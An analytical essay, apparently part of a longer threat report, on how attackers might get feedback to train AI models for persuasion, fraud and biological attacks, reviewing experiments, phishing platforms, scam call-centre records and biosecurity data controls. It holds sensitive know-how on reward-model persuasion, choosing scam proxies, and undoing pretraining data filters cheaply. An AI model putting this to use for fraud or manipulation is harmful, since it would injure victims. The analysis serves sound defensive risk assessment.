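A program can check whether a model has broken into a computer, but not whether somebody believes a lie or will send money because of it. An attacker who wants to train a model for fraud or propaganda therefore needs people's reactions or a substitute for them. The attacker can pay people to react, have another language model play the target, or count common reactions from real targets, such as clicks and replies.

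### Paying people to react

Paid participants have agreed to answer, so researchers don't have to interpret a missing reply. Participants can also rate their opinion on a scale, so every conversation produces a number and it matters much less that successes are rare.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about a political issue, before and after a conversation in which a language model tried to change their minds. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted from the conversation so far how persuasive it would be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Separately, the researchers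 trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.43 |

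For comparison, models that were simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points.

Using the reward model to choose replies raised the persuasiveness of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection by OpenAI would have to build the reward model from an open-weight model, which might not work as well.

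Imitation added almost nothing, perhaps because many of the most persuasive conversations were with people who were easy to persuade. An instruction to use facts added about as much as the reward model did. The researchers needed real people to find out which of eight instructions worked best, but they published the answer, so an attacker can use it without collecting labels.

Holding 56,283 conversations at an average of nine minutes each takes about 8,400 hours. Paying participants £12 an hour for that time would cost about £100,000, before the recruiting platform's fees. A state or a large criminal group could afford this, but a lone fraudster probably couldn't.

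General-purpose models may not need such training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people with leading models that the researchers had instructed to use information but had not trained further. Across 18,978 text conversations, the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In one test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

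The same researchers gave 43 of the debaters outcome labels. Over two four-hour sessions, these debaters reviewed transcripts of their earlier conversations, marked with how far each conversation had moved the other person. They could also see what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they did 1.0 point better, which could be chance. But when the researchers limited the model to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The debaters had only about 20 transcripts each, so more feedback might have helped, but their main disadvantage seems to have been typing speed.

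### What a rating leaves out

An attacker usually wants people to act, and a rating is only a proxy for that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. A short conversation made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, so ratings might still be of some use.

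The instruction to give facts was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7. The 2025 reward model had also made open-weight models use more facts. An attacker who trains a model on opinion ratings may therefore teach it a relatively poor way to get people to act. An increase of 16.2 points is still large, but signing takes little effort, and nobody in these experiments risked their savings.

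Ratings taken right after a conversation also overstate its lasting effect. When participants in the debate experiment were contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

People in experiments are also attentive because they are being paid to be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their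 view. The open conversation moved support for a specific proposal by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. Covert persuasion did have a small effect on a broader three-question scale.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Even on users who saw it mentioned, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing mention may be too little to persuade people. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

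Collecting labels under these conditions would be expensive. With the same error rates as in the earlier comparison of success rates, detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations takes about $15.7/d^2$ people per group. The open conversation would need about 120 people per group. The covert effect across all users was 0.034 standard deviations, so detecting it would take about 13,600 people per group, each followed for eight weeks. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce both numbers, but the covert campaign would still need over 100 times as many people. This difference matters more for propaganda than for fraud, because a scammer can usually bring up the subject openly.

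### Language models in the role of the target

Simulated people cost even less. The attacker tells a language model what kind of person to play and what that person believes, then has the persuading model write to it. The persuading model's reward is the measured change in the simulated person's opinion. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuading model this way without a large labelled dataset.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a more detailed reward, based on the simulated target's beliefs after each message. The researchers infer these beliefs from the probabilities the target gives to possible answers. The target can therefore provide a training signal even when its reply sounds unmoved. Attackers can't measure a real victim's beliefs this way.

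In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether the gains carry over to real people. They had two open-weight models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the chosen versions. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

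After that training, simulated customers preferred one model's sales pitches to the untrained version's about 56% of the time. Real people did so in 520 of 925 comparisons, also about 56%. This is good evidence that training with simulated people can make a model better at persuading real ones, at least in short texts. But the gain was small, and participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. The researchers didn't test the other two tasks on people, and the second model had barely improved at sales even in simulation. In the model they tested on people, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, although nobody had asked it to lie.

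Simulated people are much less reliable at reproducing a particular person's reaction. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change it. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. The models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One model accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed, and another rejected about three-fifths of those that had worked. A human stranger might not have done well either, but the attacker still needs a simulator that can predict these reactions accurately.

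By the earlier formula for unreliable rewards, which assumes random errors, a persuading model could learn from the best of the eight models with less than a fifth of the usual signal. However, the eight models' errors followed a pattern. People responded better to replies with new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion.

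Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so an attacker can't remove the errors by switching to another simulator. This finding also weakens one of the results in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, that the trained persuader still worked on models not used in its training, because the persuader may have learned what persuades language models in general.

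### Learning the judge's mistakes

A model trained against an imperfect judge usually improves at first, because the judge assesses the most obvious differences correctly. After that, the easiest way to get a higher score may be to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called over-optimisation.

Suppose a message contains $x$ factual claims. Real readers find it more persuasive as the claims increase, up to a point, and then they lose patience, so that its true effect is

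$$x - \frac{x^2}{20}.$$

The judge does not account for lost patience, so its score is $x$, the number of claims. As training takes the model from two or three claims to ten, the score rises and the true effect reaches its maximum. If training continues to 20 claims, the score doubles and the true effect falls to zero. An attacker who watches only the score will think training is going well throughout.

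The risk depends on how far the training can shift the model's behaviour. The reward model from 2025 only chose among 12 or 20 replies that the persuading model had already written, so it couldn't shift that behaviour far from normal. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can shift its behaviour much further, which is why *ToMAP* includes a penalty for straying from the original model.

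Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained ordinary assistants against several kinds of simulated user and had 283 people compare the results. One assistant trained with a language model that had only been told to act like a user. Its rewards kept rising, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. Most of what it had learned was specific to the simulator, though it hadn't become worse, as it would in a severe case of over-optimisation.

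Suh and colleagues got a better result when they first trained the simulator on real users' messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations. People preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time. A larger simulator model helped only if it had this training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that more capable models aren't reliably more faithful simulators. It compares 31 simulators with 451 people and finds that the simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) finds a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, including behaviour the simulators invented.

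The people in these comparisons wanted help and had no reason to distrust the assistant. A scam victim is probably harder to simulate, because the simulator has to become suspicious at the right moments. The obvious solution is to train the simulator on transcripts of real scams, which established criminal groups have and newcomers don't. Simulation is therefore most helpful to attackers who already have some real data.

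Paid people can also detect over-optimisation without supplying all the training labels. About 300 comparisons are enough to tell a 58% preference from an even split. An attacker could train against a simulator, test each new version on a few hundred people, and stop when they no longer prefer the new version. This would work for a short message, but participants would still have to judge something close to what the attacker wants.

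### Clicks, replies and views

Attackers can also get labels easily from real targets, because many more people click on a message than lose money to it. In a phishing-awareness test, a company sends its own staff a fake scam and records who clicks. The results arrive within hours, but a click shows only that somebody opened a page. That person may have been curious, or may have noticed the false address and closed the page.

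Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' middle estimate is that about one in 43 people who click on a phishing email would pay. An attacker who rewards clicks rather than payments therefore gets about 43 times as many positive labels. The extra labels help only if the wording that produces clicks also produces payments.

The wording of Herley's Nigerian emails does the opposite. Suppose the notorious story gets 100 replies, and ten of those people pay $2,000 each. A more believable story gets 1,000 replies and 15 payments. If every failed correspondence costs $20, the notorious story earns $18,200 and the believable one $10,300. A model rewarded for replies would learn to write the believable story and reduce the scammer's profit. But if a language model handles the correspondence for 20 cents a person, the believable story earns about $29,800 and the notorious one about $20,000. Replies are then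 a better proxy for profit, because attracting people who won't pay no longer costs much.

Legitimate advertisers face a milder version of this problem. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta researchers used a reward model to train a model to write advertisements, then compared it with an alternative in live tests. Meta can see reactions to everyone's advertisements, while a fraudster who buys advertisements sees only the reactions to their own.

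The proxies are worse for influence operations, covert campaigns to change public opinion. The people running one can count views, likes and shares, but they receive nothing like a payment to confirm that someone's mind has changed. In the petition experiments, behaviour changed mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't. If sharing a post is like signing a petition, a model trained on shares may mostly learn to excite the operation's existing supporters.

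Velez and colleagues divided users into thirds by the number of openings to raise the subject in their earlier conversations. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The researchers also scored covert and openly persuasive replies with a reward model that predicts which replies users will like. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so a chatbot trained to please its users might become less persuasive.

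Training for engagement can also make a model more or less truthful, and it is hard to predict which. When El and Zou trained two models to please simulated social media users, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. An operation that only wants attention may not care, but one that wants people to believe a particular claim would have to check that the model still made it.

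*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments imply. The covert chatbot's small effect supports this view. But the absence of visible effects is weak evidence against real-world influence, because measuring whether people changed their minds is as hard for outside observers as it is for the people running the campaign. An effect of 1 percentage point could decide a close election without anyone being able to detect it.

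### Short deceptions and long frauds

Simulated and paid people replace victims best when the target decides within minutes, mostly on the basis of text, and has little to lose. These cases include a first message from a stranger, a marketplace listing, a request to log in, a political argument and an appeal for a small donation. Paid people can react to any of these in a fairly realistic setting, and simulated people can supply most of the practice between those tests.

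Paid participants are a poor fit for a fraud that lasts months. If an attacker paid people to take part in a simulated romance-baiting scam for half an hour a day over eight weeks, each label would take 28 hours instead of nine minutes. Collecting as many labels as the political reward model used would take nearly 1.6 million hours and cost about £19 million at £12 an hour. Participants would also know that they couldn't lose their savings, and their willingness to risk a research bonus is weak evidence of what they would do with a pension.

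Simulated people don't need wages, but learning from long conversations with them is still difficult. If a victim pays after 1,000 messages, the payment gives almost no indication of which messages mattered. *ToMAP* reports that training directly on multi-round conversations was difficult, so its researchers trained the model one argument at a time, rewarding it for the immediate change in attitude. Suh and colleagues capped their simulated conversations at five exchanges. A romance scammer may need weeks of small talk that changes no opinions, and a model rewarded for immediate effect would learn to skip it.

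The attacker could reward each stage of the fraud separately, for example when the target replies, keeps talking for a week or makes a small first deposit. Scam syndicates already divide the work this way, so they could collect these labels as they go. The early stages would be the easiest to train, but a reply is a misleading reward, and a week of conversation may be no better because the people who chat longest may simply be lonely and have no money. The first deposit is a much better proxy, but it is also much rarer.

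An attacker could also use a general-purpose model for the long conversation and have a person make the final request for money. Gressel and colleagues found that the moderation tools they tested and providers' rules against impersonating humans did not adequately prevent this slow trust-building.

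## Weapons whose effects cannot be tested

A group with a biological or chemical weapon can't test it realistically without carrying out an attack, whereas a fraudster who distrusts a simulator can send a few hundred real messages and see what happens. The group gets few attempts, may wait days or weeks for a result, and has no safe or lawful way to measure the effect it cares about, harm to people outside a laboratory.

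Other attackers' attempts provide little data either. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts only one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those four decades, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians in 2001. Investigators concluded that the sender was a weapons researcher who had stolen the anthrax from his own laboratory. A state with an old weapons programme may have test records, but a cult or lone attacker probably couldn't get them.

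### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, members with scientific training and several years to learn from its mistakes. It tried ten times to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in a city and failed each time. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. The researchers interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult.

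According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult drove trucks past two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace in 1990, spraying a liquid they hoped contained botulinum toxin. Apparently nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. After a later release of anthrax, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

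The cult had some evidence that its toxin didn't work but sprayed it anyway. Mice exposed to the liquid stayed healthy, as did a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), senior members also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. A shortage of labels was only part of the problem, since the cult ignored negative labels from its own laboratory.

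Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous form of either agent. He adds that several later steps would probably have failed too, and that the causes remain somewhat ambiguous even with the interviews.

An attack that depends on many steps is hard to learn from even when the final result is clear. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time, and there is a 73% chance that ten attempts all fail. Perfecting one step doubles the success rate to about 6%, but there is still a 52% chance that ten attempts all fail. The group would need about 710 attempts with each version to detect the improvement, according to the earlier formula for comparing two success rates.

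Aum got much clearer results from its chemical weapons. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Others doubt that the difference is so sharp. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that people need tacit knowledge, gained only by practice, even to use a bread machine that comes with instructions.

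The sarin attacks are also a counterexample to premise 5, because the cult killed people without training a model. A shortage of labels is a greater obstacle to an attacker who wants a new weapon than to one who copies a known weapon.

### What laboratories can measure

Training a model to design a new biological weapon involves some tasks for which labels are plentiful. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, learned from about 200,000 structures determined by experiment, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). But *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that experts from OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere gave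 the lack of data as one reason why language models did not make a biological weapon more likely. The National Academies also found too little data to train models that design viruses with particular dangerous characteristics.

Each missing label has to come from an experiment, because a program can't generate it as it could for software. AI systems could master chess and Go because people know the rules of those games, but the National Academies point out that the rules of the relevant biology are generally unknown, so models have to learn them from data.

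Feedback from experiments helps models. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models chose which genes to test next in a series of harmless experiments. When the researchers hid which earlier genes had produced the desired effect, every model tested did worse. An attacker with a laboratory could therefore improve on a general-purpose model's first suggestions, at least for effects that can be observed in a dish. But how a disease would spread through a city also depends on how people behave and how health authorities respond, which no laboratory measures.

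### From written questions to laboratory work

Written questions are much easier to mark than experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on such questions from about 5% to over 17%. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a more practical skill, writing a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to manage this as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

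A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone could carry out the work. The experts who write the questions supply the technical terms and relevant facts, while a novice at the bench first has to notice that something is wrong. Each question also tests one decision, and an experiment requires many. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss model answered 85% of bioengineering questions correctly. If a project required 20 independent decisions and the model got each right 85% of the time, it would get all 20 right about 4% of the time. People can correct their mistakes, but only if they notice them. *BioEVAL* cautions against treating high accuracy as readiness for experiments.

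The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller benefit than the written tests did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a laboratory stand-in. A random half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

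The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The rates come from four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a substantial effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

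Participants had better feedback than an attacker would have. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, staff measured their results against fixed criteria, and for one task they could get an independent check within a day. Most still failed, which suggests that a shortage of labels was not the only obstacle.

Part of what the novices lacked was good advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 41% of them succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people who requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded, which made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the main obstacle. The 29 may have been the most able participants,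 so the others might not have done as well with better advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Choosing the materials was purely computational, and developers can train models on such steps without a laboratory. Training for bench work is harder. Even after OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra biology training, it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

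Hands-on skill may also be less of a barrier than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the AI group managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to be difficult without a teacher.

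### Restricting the data

Some scientists want to preserve the shortage of labels by controlling access to the most dangerous results. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic data on viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The higher levels cover experimental results that connect a virus's genetics to the harm it does, and Level 4 is for evidence about what could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known forms.

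The rules would apply to newly created data and become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code inside a secure facility and take out only results that had passed a check. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar levels for the models, with checks on who is using them.

Some developers already leave virus data out of training. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins, and Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Both models are worse at tasks involving the excluded viruses. However, when some members of the Bloomfield team trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about those viruses improved.

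Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested exclusion more directly by training matching models with and without viral proteins. Leaving the proteins out made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had little effect on other tasks. The loss was greater in larger models and varied across families of viruses. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data could spend less than $100 to undo the text filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested on language models.

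Exclusion therefore depends on keeping the data away from attackers, which is an argument for restricting access. But the same experiment makes it less clear which data to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially important for dangerous capabilities, because sequences alone reveal too little. Maiwald and colleagues' models recovered their ability to predict the measured effects of mutations after training on sequences without any measurements as labels. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that other models also predict such effects from sequences, and say they would have to revise their levels if this worked well enough. All of these tests concern laboratory measurements, so they don't show how well any model could predict harm to a population.

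Scientists also worry that restricting access to data could slow legitimate research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but researchers may need the data to recognise it. The National Academies prefer an approach in which particular developments would trigger particular responses, which *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) presents as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

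### Automated laboratories and simulation

Automated laboratories could make experimental labels much cheaper. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. But people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, but the researchers judged every outcome.

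Automated laboratories require less skill from the person requesting an experiment, and they could eventually run far more experiments than people can. Most of the new measurements would probably come from legitimate research, and attackers could use whatever the researchers published. Automation would still add only laboratory measurements, because neither robots nor people can test what a weapon would do to a city.

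Simulated experiments don't need a laboratory. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) presents an AI system that chooses its own experiments and runs them in simulators, whose builders already know the rules. A realistic simulator of disease would also differ from reality, and its errors would be harder to correct than those in a simulated computer network. Its builders would first need many of the measurements that the simulator was meant to replace. They could compare its predictions with natural outbreaks, but those provide evidence only about pathogens that already infect people.

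## Whether attackers pool their data

Attackers could make up for a shortage of labels by combining their records, as researchers in medicine and engineering often do. Herley accepts that pooling improves everyone's results but doubts that criminals do it. They compete for the same victims, so a scammer who helps a rival find them leaves fewer for himself. Each scammer probably has only his own trials to learn from, so when victims are rare, he still needs labels to find them and has to find them to get labels.

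The argument that competition discourages sharing is weaker when the people sharing aren't rivals. A scammer who has already taken everything a victim owns loses nothing by selling the victim's name. The name is also a useful positive label. Herley suggests that people who fell for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a second one that promises to recover their money. A business that sells tools to scammers gains when its customers do better, so it has a reason to pool their data. And competition doesn't stop a large organisation from combining the records of its own staff.

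### Cheats and police

Rivals who won't give their records away might still sell them, but the buyer would have to trust the seller. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) examined studies of open chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers, phishing kits and services. Cheats, known as "rippers", were very common. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass. The channel's administrator offered commands for checking cards, but they didn't work and may have been a way to steal the numbers.

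Herley and Florêncio explain how cheating can stop trade altogether. Suppose the quality of the goods, $q$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above $q$, and buyers would pay up to $1.5q$ if they could see the quality. At a price $p$, sellers offer only goods with a quality below $p$, so the average quality is $p/2$. Buyers will then pay at most

$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75p,$$

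which is less than the price. Nobody trades, even though every item is worth more to a buyer than to its seller.

Outcome records would be even harder to sell than stolen cards. A buyer can test a card, but anyone can invent a table of 10,000 failed messages. To check a claim that a new wording doubles a 0.1% success rate, the buyer would need about 23,500 attempts with each wording, which is the work the records were supposed to save. However, records remain useful to the first buyer after a second buys them, whereas a stolen card is worth little once somebody else has emptied the account.

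In markets for stolen data, the seller knows how he got a card and the buyer finds out whether it yields any money, but the buyer has no reason to report back. Prices don't supply this information either, because a low price can mean that a type of card is hard to use or just that most of the sellers are cheats. In one of Herley and Florêncio's examples, a working card is worth $35 and buyers insist on doubling their money, so a price of $3.50 implies that 80% of the cards are fake.

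This evidence is old and concerns dealings between strangers, and none of the studies confirmed a completed sale. Herley and Florêncio expected successful criminals to avoid such markets by dealing repeatedly with the same partners and forming gangs. If they were right, the best data should build up inside lasting organisations.

Records can also become evidence. Investigate Europe's *Behind the scam* reports that police who raided call centres in Serbia seized a training video on what staff should say if the police came. Lexfo's *Opendir to phishing operator* describes how researchers identified a Nigerian phisher after malware on his device had stolen his passwords, including the one to his phishing database. Pooling increases this risk because every member can expose all the others. If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of leaking the shared records in a given year, the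 chance that at least one does is about 40%.

### Phishing platforms

Many phishers rent their tools from a platform that supplies fake login pages and collects what victims type into them. The platform's owner doesn't compete with these customers the way they compete with each other, and could learn from all of their data.

Tycoon2FA was one of the largest such platforms until Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted it in March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), a month's access started at $350, and customers' campaigns sent tens of millions of messages a month, reaching more than 500,000 organisations. Each customer had a control panel that recorded valid and invalid sign-in attempts and whether the platform had captured a session cookie, which lets an attacker into the account without a password. The panel sorted victims by location, browser and the service they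 thought they were signing in to.

These are good labels for one step of the attack, from opening the page to giving up the account, and they include some failures. They don't cover the steps before and after. The platform didn't send emails, so its panel had no record of people who ignored them. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) explains that criminals used other services to send the emails and to make money from the stolen accounts. Microsoft describes a separate panel for each customer and doesn't report that the developer combined their data.

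Other platform owners collect data from all their customers. Security Affairs' *BulletProftLink PhaaS platform seized* describes "double theft", in which a phishing kit sends a copy of every stolen password to the platform's owners unless the customer changes the settings. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked more than 140,000 phishing sites in one year to the platform Sniper Dz, which is free, perhaps because its owners also keep the stolen passwords. Netcraft's *Hidden Email Addresses in Phishing Kits* gives an example in which 1,000 criminals each set up ten sites and every site catches 100 victims. Each criminal would get 1,000 passwords, and the kit's author would get a million.

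Stolen passwords record only successes, so even a million of them can't show which fake page works best. The owner of a phishing service who also hosts the sites, as Sniper Dz does for some users, could count the visitors who left without typing anything.

The Norwegian security company mnemonic found that the phishing software Magic Cat, whose developer is known as Darcula, streams each character victims type to the person running the campaign. That person can therefore see where a victim stopped. SC Media's *Massive credit card theft conducted by Darcula PhaaS* reports that more than 600 operators stole 884,000 cards in seven months, from over 13 million clicks. This is about one card for every 15 clicks, far above the success rates in Herley's examples, although the operators still have to turn stolen cards into money.

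It is unclear whether the developer can see all these results. A central server recorded licences and the address of every installation that requested activation. The software also accepted certain requests without a login, but mnemonic couldn't tell whether this was a deliberate backdoor or a mistake. The researchers easily joined the channel that carried one campaign's stolen data, watched hundreds of victims in real time, and later reported their findings to the police. The business evidently survived the risk of arrest, since urlscan's *Darcula aka. "Magic Cat"* (2026) describes the software as still developing and expanding into fake online shops.

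Even an owner who could see every customer's results could be misled by pooling them. Suppose experienced phishers get a password from 10% of visitors and beginners from 2%, whichever of two fake pages they use. If experienced phishers supply 80% of the visitors to the first page and 20% of the visitors to the second, the pooled success rates are 8.4% and 3.6%. The first page looks more than twice as good, even though the pages are equally effective. Comparing pages within each customer's traffic would avoid this mistake, but none of these investigations describes an owner doing so.

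### Fraud run as a firm

The best-documented labels in fraud come from call centres that sell fake investments. A whistleblower gave Swedish Television 1.9 terabytes of files from two such operations. According to *Scam Empire*, an analysis by the digital forensics group Qurium, the larger operation had offices in four countries and took $247 million from 27,000 victims between 2021 and 2024. The smaller one, in Georgia, took $35 million from 6,000 victims.

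Both kept customer databases like those of an ordinary sales company, recording each victim's profile, deposits and withdrawals, as well as each agent's performance. Qurium's *The Milking* reproduces an agent's notes on a 63-year-old Canadian, which record his marital status, bank, income, lack of investing experience, and enthusiasm for a trading system supposedly connected to Elon Musk. After the first deposit, another department took over and tried to get more.

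Qurium (2025) reports that, according to the larger operation's internal "conversion reports", 7% of the people who signed up paid. If that rate held throughout, about 360,000 people signed up and paid nothing, alongside the 27,000 victims. The operation had tens of thousands of positive examples, far more than the hundreds Herley had in mind. It also knew how much each person had paid and could be sure of every success because the money had arrived.

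The files also contained more than 20,000 hours of recorded calls, according to Which?'s *Scam Empire*. That is over twice the conversation time used for the political persuasion reward model, and a fraud group could use such recordings to build a more realistic simulated victim. The records would need work first, because OCCRP, the journalism organisation that coordinated the investigation, found the marketing accounts "messy and incomplete", and a recording is a label only if someone can match it to a deposit. Agents also cause some of the recorded failures. If they give up quickly on people who seem poor, the database will seem to confirm that such people don't pay. Qurium describes managers using the records to track profits and staff performance, not to train models.

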